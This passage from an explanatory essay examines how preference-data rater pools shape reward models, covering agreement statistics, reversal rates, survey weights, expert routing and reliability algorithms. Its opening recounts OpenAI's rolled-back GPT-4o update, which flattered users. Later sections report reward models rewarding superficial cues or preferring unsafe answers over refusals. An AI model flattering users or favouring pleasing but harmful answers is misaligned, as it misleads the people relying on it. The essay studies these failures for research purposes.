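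Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company went with the users' favorable response and finished releasing the update on April 25. Three days later it began restoring the previous version, and it has since called the launch the wrong decision.

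Like a small group of outvoted raters, the testers had noticed a real problem. But they were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written guide to model behavior, not psychologists or doctors. In Coyne's terms, they extended the designers' judgment. One episode can't show how far to trust such unease, and OpenAI did not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

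The case is less informative about how to sample raters. OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the clicks contributed. The people clicking were ChatGPT's own users, who are arguably the target population, though OpenAI did not say whether they differed from users who did not click. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. If that is right, even a representative sample of users might have led to the same mistake, because a flattering answer can please people when they read it but serve them badly later.

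In the same statement, OpenAI acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit all 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. It promised to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and it planned an early testing phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. Because these testers would be volunteers, their views could differ from those of users who never signed up.

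## How can a team find out whose judgment is missing?

To find out whose judgment is missing from a volunteer group or any other rater pool, a team has to list whose judgment it needs and compare that list with its records. It then has to ask people outside the pool to rate some of the same answers, and check what the reward model has learned.

### Decide whose judgment each prompt needs

The team starts by sorting a sample of its prompts by subject and deciding who should judge each subject. Questions about drug interactions need a pharmacist or doctor. Advice on a baby's fever needs several children's nurses or pediatricians. For the comic sketch about the shopkeeper, the team might sample from all adults in the countries where the model is available and include enough people from immigrant families to analyze their choices separately.

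The team should do this before it looks at its raters, or it may be tempted to describe the pool it already has. "Our users" is too vague, because it could mean paying customers or everyone who tries the product. It also leaves out people like the shopkeeper's son, who may have to hear the joke without ever using the model.

### Compare the list with the records

A data statement accompanies a dataset and describes where the text came from and who rated it, including the raters' languages, backgrounds and training. For an audit, it should also explain how the team screened raters and whose work it removed. The team needs per-rater labels as well, meaning each judgment with an identifier for the person who made it.

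A data statement alone can make coverage look better than it is. Suppose 2% of raters have medical training and the team assigns three raters at random to each comparison. The team can truthfully report having medically trained raters, but about 94% of the comparisons about medicine will have none. Counting raters instead of judgments can also mislead. A group with 10% of the target population and 8% of the raters looks well represented, but if its members supplied only 2% of the judgments, its share of the judgments is a fifth of its share of the population.

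Even with per-rater labels, a team can't run every test. Jha tried to compare rater pools in four datasets but could do so in only two. In PRISM, each conversation has one participant, so no two people rated the same answers. HelpSteer2's original release contained only merged scores, without rater identities.

PRISM's identifiers let a team test a reward model on people whose choices were not in its training data. *PEBS* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on 1,113 participants correctly predicted 64% of the choices made by 278 others. A team could run the same test after leaving everyone from one country or profession out of the training data.

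### What agreement statistics hide

Where raters did judge the same items, the team can calculate inter-rater agreement. For two raters, the usual statistic is Cohen's κ:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose they agree on 80 of 100 comparisons. If each picks answer A half the time, p_e is 0.5 and κ is 0.6. If each picks A 90% of the time, p_e is 0.82 and κ is −0.11.

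Krippendorff's α starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. It works with any number of raters, even if each has judged only some of the items, which is common in preference data. It can also count a small difference on a rating scale as less disagreement than a large one.

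Raters can score highly on both statistics by making the same mistakes. Suppose several lay raters give identical answers on 100 comparisons, including ten where they share a medical misconception. Their κ is 1. A pharmacist who disagrees with them only on those ten has a κ of 0.8 with each of them, if A and B each win about half the time. Adding her lowers average agreement, even though she is the only rater who can correct the errors, so a team that treats κ as a measure of quality would have a reason to drop her.

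A team can measure agreement within each group of raters and then between groups. If pharmacists agree among themselves and lay raters do too, but the two groups disagree, the preference data will depend heavily on which group does the rating. If agreement is low both within and between groups, the cause is more likely to be unclear prompts, careless ratings or personal taste.

### Have outsiders rate a random sample

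Next, the team asks independent experts, or members of a group it suspects is missing, to judge a random sample of comparisons without seeing the original labels. The reversal rate is the share of comparisons on which the old and new pools pick opposite winners. The sample should include lopsided comparisons as well as close ones, because Jha found that experts' and crowdworkers' labels differed about as often when the two models were far apart in quality as when they were closely matched.

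For a reversal rate p measured on n comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A team needs about 350 comparisons to measure a rate near Jha's 9% to within 3 points. If outsiders reverse 32 of the 350, the estimate is 9.1%, with an interval from 6.1% to 12.2%. Halving the margin to 1.5 points takes about 1,400 comparisons.

A single reversal rate for the whole dataset can hide a serious problem in one subject. If outsiders reverse 30% of medical comparisons and 5% of the others, and medicine makes up a tenth of the data, the overall rate is only 7.5%. A random sample of 350 would include about 35 medical comparisons, too few for a useful estimate. The team should instead draw a separate sample for each subject where mistakes would cause serious harm.

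The team should also decide in advance how to treat ties and split votes. On the full MultiPref dataset, Jha got the lowest rate by calling every split vote a tie, and the highest by settling splits in favor of answer A wherever one rater had chosen it. Counting only comparisons on which each pool agrees internally avoids the problem, but only 27.6% of the dataset qualified. At that rate, a team would need about 1,270 comparisons to end up with 350.

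The reversal rate also needs a baseline, because a second group of lay raters would reverse some of the first group's choices. If the second lay group reverses 8% of the choices and pharmacists reverse 9%, expertise explains few of the pharmacists' reversals. If the second lay group reverses only 2%, expertise probably explains many more of them. The team should use several pharmacists, because the margin of error accounts for chance in which comparisons were sampled but not for one pharmacist's habits.

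Finally, someone has to read the reversed comparisons to separate factual errors, as over ibuprofen, from differences in values, as over the comic sketch.

### Test the reward model by group and subject

The team can then check how often the reward model agrees with each group's choices. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) did this for nine reward models, using ratings from PRISM. For each trait, it measured the gap between a model's highest and lowest agreement rates across groups.

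| Trait | Gap, lowest to highest of the nine models | Models with a statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 points | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 points | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 points | 9 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 points | 8 |
| Education | 2.5–6.0 points | 2 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 points | 4 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 points | 8 |

The evidence of a gap is stronger for ethnicity than for English proficiency, although the gaps for English proficiency are often wider. The gap between the groups a reward model agrees with most and least tends to grow when a trait has many groups or some very small ones, because small samples produce extreme results by chance. If a reward model agrees with a group 64% of the time, the margin of error is about 13 points with 50 comparisons and 3 points with 1,000.

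The topics PRISM's participants chose may also explain some of the gaps, because some prompts lead to closer contests than others. Li and colleagues suggest that an uneven global supply of raters caused the gaps, but they did not trace any model's gap to the people who rated its training data.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) avoided the difference in topics by using US opinion surveys. It compared how seven reward models scored the possible survey answers with how 60 demographic groups answered. The models tended to favor the same groups, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order. Their scores best matched the answers of people from the American South and people with less formal education. Prompting the models to reflect a particular group did not remove the bias.

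That result is surprising if we expect reward models to reflect highly educated raters, but the measure may explain part of it. Elle converted each model's scores into percentages for the possible answers. A model that scores all the answers about equally produces a nearly even split, which may resemble the responses of a divided group even if the model has learned nothing about that group's views.

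Researchers can isolate a cause more cleanly by changing one detail of the text. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared matched texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. Reward models were about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences on the African American Language texts. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a test that kept the answer identical and changed only the person described in the prompt. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored the answer higher when that person was white or male. These tests show unequal treatment, but not whether the model shares a group's judgment of what makes a good answer.

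Averages can also hide biases that point in opposite directions. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models. Leading ones tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but prefer stereotypes about gender and profession, so an overall bias score near zero did not mean they were neutral. Models with higher scores on a standard benchmark tended to be better at avoiding racial stereotypes (a correlation of 0.56) but not gender stereotypes (−0.37).

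Tests by subject need reference answers that qualified people have checked, because testing the model on more labels from the original pool gives it credit for repeating the pool's mistakes. The wording of the prompt can also affect the score. On one set of everyday moral questions, a model that Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested chose correctly 39.4% of the time with their usual prompt and 99.6% of the time with one that gave explicit instructions. A low score may therefore reflect a badly posed question rather than missing judgment.

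### Look for learned cues

A team can check whether a reward model relies on superficial cues by measuring how closely its scores follow length, tone and sycophancy, as in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025). This check only works for cues the team has thought of. Other methods search the preference data for what raters seem to reward and describe it in words.

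*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model pairs of answers with the raters' choices. The model proposes principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests how well each predicts choices across the dataset. The principles that predict best form a short "constitution", and a language model then tries to reproduce the original choices from that list alone.

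To test whether the method could detect unusual preferences, the researchers reversed the labels on a set of human comparisons, so that the "preferred" answer was the one most people had rejected. Given a list of principles drawn from 65 reversed comparisons, GPT-4o predicted the reversed labels on 65 new ones well above chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same kind of list, so the result depends on which model applies the principles. A list may also fail to explain choices made by weighing several criteria at once. Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) try to address this problem in *Democratic ICAI*.

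In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first look at how the answers differ. They convert each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and subtract one set from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe each difference using about four of 32 recurring features. A language model names the features, and a regression estimates how much each one changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after accounting for length.

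| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 points |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes environmental sustainability | −34 points |

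Anthropic's data would tend to penalize a nurse who asks a baby's age before answering, or a pharmacist who expresses justified doubt. The figure for sustainability shows why a team should read examples before drawing conclusions. Raters had rejected answers that brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant, such as when someone asked what to wear to a formal event. Without reading those examples, a team might conclude that the raters didn't care about the environment, even though 75% of them described themselves as politically center or left.

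The researchers also tested whether one of these preferences affected training. Chatbot Arena users often chose an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on their choices picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, compared with 25% by chance. After the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where this feature was strongest, the figure rose to 46.2%.

The same method can find dissenters if each label is linked to the rater who gave it. Community Alignment's raters generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

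On five datasets, 43 of the 50 features from this method helped predict raters' choices, compared with 28 of 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. But the method is better suited to finding out what raters like than what they don't know. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, because the numbers that represent an answer's meaning are unlikely to capture whether it is right. They would have tried to exclude the ibuprofen question.

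### Check whether raters change over time

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who warned that distressing work may shift raters' judgment, proposed a framework in 2026 to audit for this. It covers rater state, meaning a rater's mood, attention and ability to regulate emotion during the work. They suspect that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay practical advice.

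A team with timestamps and rater identifiers could check whether raters' choices drift during a session, especially after many prompts about violence or self-harm, and whether many raters change at once. Before attributing the drift to strain, the team would have to rule out changes in the prompts, the instructions or the models that wrote the answers. If the drift disappears after adjusting for those changes, strain becomes a less likely explanation.

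Outsiders without these records could examine a model's answers instead. Under the framework, they would give the model 200 prompts, divided equally among traumatic events, loneliness, neutral requests and ambiguous safety cases, and measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how much practical direction it gives. If strained raters shaped the model, these features should be strongest in answers to people in distress.

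Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tried the framework on data, but they plan a pilot with three versions of the open model Tulu 3 from successive stages of training. The pilot would test whether the measurements are reliable. It could not show that strain had affected human raters, partly because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and much less comes from people who compare answers.

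### What an audit can't recover

A team can't learn the views of people missing from a dataset by analyzing it. The team has to ask them, and an outside dataset may have left them out too. Li and colleagues warn that PRISM may overrepresent people who speak English and use the internet, so a reward model that agrees equally with all of PRISM's groups might still agree poorly with people who aren't in it.

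Asking a language model to play the missing person is a poor substitute for asking that person. *Necessary for What?* (2026) tested how well language models predicted people's answers to surveys. When the models also had each person's demographic profile, they detected nearly twice as many real differences between groups. But about one in nine of the differences they detected went in the wrong direction, with or without the profile.

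Collecting demographic data can put raters' privacy at risk. Raters may not want an employer to know their religion or ethnicity, and a few traits can identify someone in a pool of 40 people even without a name. A team can make the questions voluntary, store the answers separately and report only on larger groups. These precautions also make the audit less informative, because people may decline to answer and a broad category such as "Asian" can hide the group the team wanted to find.

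A person's demographic group is also a weak predictor of how they will judge a particular answer. In *PluriHarms*, for example, personal traits and their combinations explained only 6.9% of the variation in harm scores. Group differences can still change the overall result. Suppose that 60% of women and 50% of men prefer answer A, and the target population is half women. Guessing A for everyone is right 55% of the time, and knowing each person's gender doesn't improve that accuracy. Yet if the pool had no women, its data would show an even split instead of a 55% preference for A.

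## How can data collection bring the missing raters in?

A developer whose rater pool has no women has to recruit some. Recruiting costs money, so the developer must decide how many people to recruit from each missing group, which questions to give them, and whether to ask them for more than a vote.

### Quotas and survey weights

A quota sets how many raters of each kind a developer recruits. If a group makes up 20% of the public and the developer wants 1,000 raters, the quota is 200. A developer who falls short can use survey weights, which make some raters' judgments count more than others':

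weight = group's share of the public / group's share of the pool

Suppose recruiters find only 20 of the 200. The group then supplies 2% of the raters, so each of its members gets a weight of 0.20/0.02 = 10, and everyone else gets 0.80/0.98, or about 0.816. This restores the balance, but a fifth of the result now depends on 20 people. Statisticians measure the lost precision with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted raters who would give a similarly precise estimate:

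effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here Σw is 1,000 and Σw² is about 2,653, so the effective sample size is about 377. The developer has paid 1,000 people for the precision of 377. If 100 of the 1,000 had belonged to the group, which is half the quota, their weight would be 2 and the effective sample size would be 900.

If the group has no raters at all, the formula divides by zero. The developer can substitute another group's raters, but only by assuming that both groups would choose alike. If they did, the missing group's absence would not have biased the data.

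Quotas and weights can also fail when the people who sign up differ from the rest of their group. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, give the example of a cyclist who is annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes. She is more likely than others to accept a job labeling photos of bike-lane violations, and to see a violation in an ambiguous photo. Balancing the pool by age and gender won't correct for this, because annoyed cyclists can be of any age or gender. Quotas and weights also rely on demographic answers, which some crowdworkers falsify to protect their privacy.

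Eckman, Plank and Kreuter also consider training raters until their backgrounds affect their judgments less, but warn that this is expensive and hard to do at scale. Such training could help when raters are checking facts, but it would teach the shopkeeper's son to set aside the opinion about accent jokes that the developer hired him to give.

### Do weights improve a trained model?

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested weighting in a simulation. The simulated public had two equally common types of people, one more likely than the other to call a tweet offensive. They generated 12 labels for each of 3,000 tweets, six from each type, and then deleted three of the six from the more sensitive type. To restore the balance, they copied the remaining three.

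Text classifiers trained on the unbalanced labels were worse at estimating what share of people would find a tweet offensive, and the error grew as the two types moved further apart. Copying the labels reduced the error to about the level of the balanced dataset. Scores for classifying tweets as offensive or not hardly differed between the datasets, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the bias. If 70% of the public find a tweet offensive and a model estimates 55%, the model's yes-or-no answer is still correct.

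Copying labels doesn't add new information. Six labels with a weight of 1 and three with a weight of 2 have an effective sample size of eight, less than the nine labels collected. The method also brought no clear benefit for hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, although the results looked better on ambiguous tweets.

The simulation made weighting look easier than it is, because only a rater's type shifted their judgments and the researchers knew everyone's type. In real preference data, developers have to guess which traits matter. In a keynote, Eckman (2025) listed two basic questions as still open: which population to weight to and how to use the weights in training.

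Developers also need the weights for testing. Oh and Zheng (2026), in *Survey-aware Machine Learning*, set out nine steps for carrying a health survey's weights and sampling design through training, cross-validation and evaluation. The same logic applies to preference data, because a reward model trained on weighted choices but tested on unweighted ones can score lower because it learned what the underrepresented group wanted.

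Survey answers simulated by language models are a poor substitute for people's, but a small number of real responses can partly correct them. The methods in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) kept bias within 5% in estimates for the population and its subgroups, with as few as 100 human responses, about 1% of a full survey. Such methods essentially measure the model's error on real people and subtract it. If the model predicts that 68% of them will choose answer A and only 55% do, the developer lowers the model's other estimates for A by 13 points.

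This corrects an average but doesn't make the simulated label on any single comparison more reliable. The 100 people also have to be found within the missing group, because if that group makes up 2% of the public, a random sample of 100 will include about two of its members.

### Getting a usable judgment from each rater

New raters add little if the labeling form discourages them from thinking or admitting ignorance. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe an experiment that gave half the labelers a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall mix of labels did not change, which suggests that people don't use the option just to avoid work. In another study, labelers marked themselves uncertain more often on some kinds of text, and the trained model did poorly on the same kinds. Developers can therefore use "don't know" answers to decide which kinds of text need an expert.

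The layout and order of questions also affect the labels. Labelers flagged more hate speech and offensive language when the two questions appeared on separate screens, and models trained on those labels performed better. In another experiment, labelers flagged fewer tweets as the session went on. Showing items in random order keeps this drift from always affecting the same items, though it does not remove it. Eckman (2025) recommends writing instructions at an eighth-grade reading level and testing them before the main job starts. These fixes cost far less than recruiting more people.

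### More comparisons or more raters for each?

A developer who can afford 3,000 judgments could have one rater judge each of 3,000 comparisons or three raters judge each of 1,000. Suppose raters choose the right answer 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The first plan produces 2,100 right labels and 900 wrong ones. The second produces 784 right labels and 216 wrong ones by majority vote. A larger share of its labels are right, but the reward model is trained on a third as many comparisons. The first plan is often better for training, because random errors tend to cancel across similar comparisons.

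If the aim is to estimate an average, such as how often a group prefers cautious answers, the most efficient number of raters per comparison is

k = √[(cost of a new comparison / cost of a judgment) × (variance between raters / variance between comparisons)]

The variance between raters is how much they differ on the same comparison. When the two variances are equal, k is 1 if preparing a comparison costs about as much as judging it, and 4 if a physician charges $20 to write each prompt and lay raters charge $1.25 per judgment. k is higher in the second case because it would be wasteful to buy an expensive prompt and ask only one person about it.

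Repeated rating is also worth paying for when the developer needs to know about a particular comparison. One vote can't show that the public is split over the comic sketch about the shopkeeper, and a test set with unreliable labels will mislead its users.

However, random assignment needs many raters per item to reliably include someone from a small group. If the group supplies 10% of raters, five randomly assigned raters include at least one member only 41% of the time, and reaching 90% takes 22 raters. A developer who knows that a joke concerns immigrants can instead assign one rater from an immigrant family and four from other families. The first rater then has 20% of the votes, so if immigrant families are 10% of the public, the developer should weight that vote by 0.5 and each of the others by 1.125 when estimating overall opinion.

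Developers can collect one judgment on every comparison and extra judgments on a subset. For 10,000 comparisons, one judgment on each plus four more on 1,000 of them makes 14,000 judgments, compared with 50,000 if five raters judge everything. The 1,000 should include a random sample as well as comparisons that look contentious, because raters who share a misconception won't flag the comparisons it affects.

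### Sending questions to the right people

Miranda and colleagues, who built MultiPref in 2024, also studied which comparisons to send to people and which to an LLM judge. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform with different divisions of the work, and picked the division with the best predicted performance. The resulting mix of judgments produced better reward models than human or LLM judgments alone. Human judgment was especially useful on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex intentions.

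Routing matters more when the human is a specialist, because specialists can cost far more. For their benchmark of reward models that handle images, Yasunaga and colleagues recruited specialists for each of 30 college subjects and offered experts $250 an hour through the data-labeling company Surge AI. The median in the union's survey of US data workers was $15 an hour. The table applies both rates to 10,000 comparisons, assuming five minutes each and excluding vendors' fees.

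| Plan | Pay |
|---|---|
| One lay rater on every comparison | $12,500 |
| Three experts on 1,000 comparisons, one lay rater on the rest | $73,750 |
| One expert on every comparison | $208,333 |
| Three experts on every comparison | $625,000 |

Experts can be worth paying even where an answer key exists, because they can catch flawed reasoning behind a correct final result. For questions on the 30 subjects and in mathematics, Yasunaga and colleagues selected answers whose final result matched the key. The experts still rejected about 40% of these examples for flaws in the reasoning.

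The saving in the table's second row depends on finding the 1,000 comparisons that need an expert. Lay raters can't reliably identify them. For example, the question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets looks routine to anyone who doesn't know about the interaction. It is safer to route comparisons by subject, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* did for code and languages, and to have experts check a random sample of those the lay raters kept. A needless referral costs about $20, while a missed one can put a dangerous answer into the training data labeled as the better one.

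A model's uncertainty is an unreliable signal too. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) had four language models rate online posts for hate speech, violence, offensiveness or unacceptability. When models chose a rating that no human had given, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. A developer who asks for human help only when a model is unsure would miss some of its most unusual judgments. Lai and colleagues suggest sending such cases to the reviewers whose judgments least resemble the model's, but they have not tested this.

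### Corrections and critiques

If two answers both omit the warning about ibuprofen, a pharmacist could rewrite the better one, and the developer could pair her version with the original. The two versions would differ mainly in the missing fact. They would also differ in length, so the developer should ask for cuts as well as additions, or the reward model may learn to favor longer answers. At $250 an hour, a 20-minute correction costs about $83, four times as much as a five-minute vote.

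A critique is quicker to write. If an expert writes "This leaves out the interaction with blood-pressure drugs," a second expert can check the claim and a developer can turn it into a rule for other answers. But nobody can look up whether a critique about values is right, so the developer has to find out how many people share it and how strongly they feel.

In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI collected critiques of this kind from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four answers to a prompt, then rated criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). They could also write their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

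In the full version of the dataset, an answer earns points for each criterion it meets:

points = average rating × (number of people who rated the criterion)^(1/4)

A criterion that one person rates at 8 is worth 8 points, and one that 16 people rate at 8 on average is worth 16. A lone objector therefore has half the influence of 16 people, rather than the sixteenth that a simple count would give.

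The condensed version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views in the pool. On a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted relevant Islamic context. The condensed version includes neither request.

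To test the criteria, the researchers asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Both versions of the criteria predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60% of the time and matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. Leaving out the minority's criteria did not lower accuracy on this test, but the test measures agreement with typical participants, so it would show little effect from the omission. Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to compare versions of GPT-5 and did not report training a model on them.

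### Public input on the rules

Developers can also ask the public about the rules that guide the ratings. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI system and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules that had support across different opinion groups. This model showed less social bias than one trained on rules the company had written, and it performed about equally well on language and mathematics. Requiring support across groups stops a majority from imposing a rule that a minority rejects, but it also excludes rules that matter a great deal to one group and that others oppose.

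The participants who supplied the CoVal criteria never read OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written rules for how models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025). To find disagreements, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking use the Model Spec to rank the same answers the participants had ranked. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% agreement may be partly circular, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data.

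The company used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed rule changes. In the first, a model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the participants' reasons and drafted changes by hand. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated process missed this preference, but the manual method will not scale to many more participants.

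OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed some and rejected others. Its reviewers worried about risks that people judging single answers had no reason to consider, such as large-scale political manipulation.

In Coyne's terms, the participants gave evidence but had no authority, because OpenAI could overrule them. The study also did little for dissenters, since the company focused on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI did not ask participants whether they agreed with the final wording. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes continuing investment in this kind of public feedback.

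### Time to deliberate

OpenAI acknowledged that its participants judged answers in isolation and had little chance to weigh principles against each other. It called for methods that give people more context and more time to deliberate. Small groups of raters could deliberate in the same way as experts who disagree, by reading one another's reasons and then judging again separately.

Keeping the votes from before and after a discussion shows how far opinions converged, but a developer needs the raters' written reasons to tell persuasion from social pressure. At $15 an hour, a half-hour discussion among five people costs $37.50, compared with $6.25 for five quick votes. That is too much for a whole dataset but affordable for a few hundred disputed comparisons.

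### Is a larger headcount enough?

Developers who recruit many people from a neglected group should still check whether the finished model reflects those people's judgments. Lai and colleagues looked for a link between a group's size in a dataset and how closely language models resembled its members. The dataset contained 4,554 online comments, each rated for offensiveness by about 32 people from around the world.

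For each rating, they measured how far the model's probabilities were from the person's choice. On a five-point scale, the score is

[(1 − p_chosen)² + sum of p² over the other four ratings] / 5

where p is the probability the model gave to each rating. Suppose a model gives a comment an 80% chance of being a 0 and a 20% chance of being a 1. A person who rates it 0 gets a score of 0.016, and one who rates it 3 gets 0.336. The researchers summarized each person by the quartiles of these scores. They built a similar profile of the model, the "ghost annotator", from the cases in which it chose a rating that no human had given. They then calculated what share of each demographic group was in the quarter of raters most similar to the ghost.

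If group membership made no difference, about 25% of each group would be in the closest quarter. When the researchers built the ghost from three other datasets, only 21–22% of men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa were in that quarter, even though they were the largest group, with 169 members. The figure was 28–29% for the 133 women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. Lai and colleagues conclude that adding raters from a group is not enough to make models match its judgments. They suspect the mismatch comes from the text on which the models first learned language.

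The evidence for this conclusion is weak. With 169 people, the 95% margin of error is about 6.5 points, so a share of 21–22% could be chance. When the researchers built the ghost from the same dataset as the raters, the young African men's share ranged from 13% to 27% across the four models, and they were the least similar group for only two of them. The similarity measure also compares the proportions between the quartiles and ignores their overall size, so two people would look identical even if one's scores were all twice as high as the other's.

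More importantly, the researchers only prompted the models and never trained them on these ratings. The number of African men in the dataset therefore couldn't affect the models' answers, and the study can't show whether hiring more of them would help. Researchers could test this by training the same model with different numbers of these men's ratings and testing each version on ratings from other African men. If the mismatch begins in the original training text, a small set of new ratings may not remove it, as Christian and colleagues found with the values that reward models inherit from Llama and Gemma.

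## Can training methods protect judgments that few raters share?

Recruiting domain experts and dissenters does little good if training then treats their disagreement with other raters as error. Some methods tend to do this because they estimate each rater's reliability and give less weight to those who seem unreliable. Others preserve disagreement by learning how opinions vary, or by training for whichever group the model performs worst for.

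### Estimating reliability from agreement

Many reliability methods build on an algorithm that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It takes several raters' labels for the same items and estimates both the correct labels and each rater's error rates, without an answer key:

1. Guess the correct label for each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with these guesses, and make an error table showing how often the rater gives each label when a particular label is correct.
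3. Use the error tables to recalculate the probability that each label is correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Step 3 can overrule a majority. Suppose the error tables show that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first picks answer B and the other two pick A. If A and B were equally likely to begin with, the odds in favor of B are

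(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4

so B has an 80% chance of being correct.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested Dawid and Skene's algorithm in a simulation with 1,500 yes-or-no items. The raters were five experts, five mediocre raters and two who were right no more than half the time. The algorithm recovered the correct labels six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote did. A simpler rule, which raised a rater's weight after each agreement with the consensus, barely improved on the vote. Mediocre raters agreed with the consensus often enough to reach the same maximum weight as experts.

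### When the consensus is wrong

The algorithm can fail when most raters make the same mistake. For example, five people might judge 100 comparisons about medicines. Three lay raters share a misconception that leads them to the wrong answer on 30 comparisons, and they get the other 70 right. A pharmacist gets all 100 right. A careless rater shares the lay raters' beliefs but clicks the answer they didn't intend on 30 random comparisons.

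| Rater | Agrees with the consensus | Is actually right |
|---|---|---|
| Each lay rater | 100% | 70% |
| Pharmacist | 70% | 100% |
| Careless rater | 70% | About 58% |

The lay raters always form a majority, so step 1 treats their answers as correct. Step 2 gives them perfect scores and rates the pharmacist and the careless rater equally, at 70%. Step 3 confirms the lay raters' answers, and the algorithm stops. It also assumes that raters err independently, so it counts one shared misconception as three separate pieces of evidence.

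The developer needs other information to tell the pharmacist from the careless rater. Having the raters repeat some comparisons would expose the careless rater, who would make mistakes on different ones the second time. It would not expose the lay raters' shared misconception, which the developer could detect by checking 20 randomly chosen comparisons against a drug reference. On average, the pharmacist would get all 20 right, each lay rater 14 and the careless rater about 12.

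The developer should calculate the error tables from those 20 comparisons alone. If the algorithm's guesses on the other 80 also counted, the lay raters would still appear 94% accurate and the pharmacist only 76%. A perfect score on 20 comparisons doesn't prove that the pharmacist never errs, so the developer might credit her with 95% accuracy. Her vote would then add ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, to the log-odds, enough to outweigh the combined 2.54 from the three lay raters.

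### Comparing raters with the model

Dawid and Skene's algorithm needs several raters per item, but preference data often has only one. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, get around this by comparing each choice with the predictions of the language model they are training. They estimate the probability that a recorded choice is correct as

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

Here p is the probability the model currently gives to the rater's choice, and η is the rater's estimated reliability. Training then minimizes

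−[w ln p + (1 − w) ln(1 − p)]

and moves η toward the average w of that rater's choices.

Suppose the pharmacist starts with a reliability of 0.9 and picks the warning about ibuprofen, but the model gives the warning only a 5% chance (p = 0.05) of being the better answer. Then w is 0.32. Training pushes the model toward her choice with a strength of w − p, or 0.27, compared with 0.95 if the developer had accepted her choice as correct. Her estimated reliability also falls, and if it drops below 0.5, training starts pushing the model away from the answers she picks. The method would treat a careless rater who made the same choices the same way.

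The outcome is different if the model has already learned about the interaction. If it gives the warning a 95% chance, w is above 0.99 for the pharmacist's choice and 0.32 for that of a lay rater who picks the friendly yes. RE-PO can therefore protect a lone expert when the model already tends to favor her choice.

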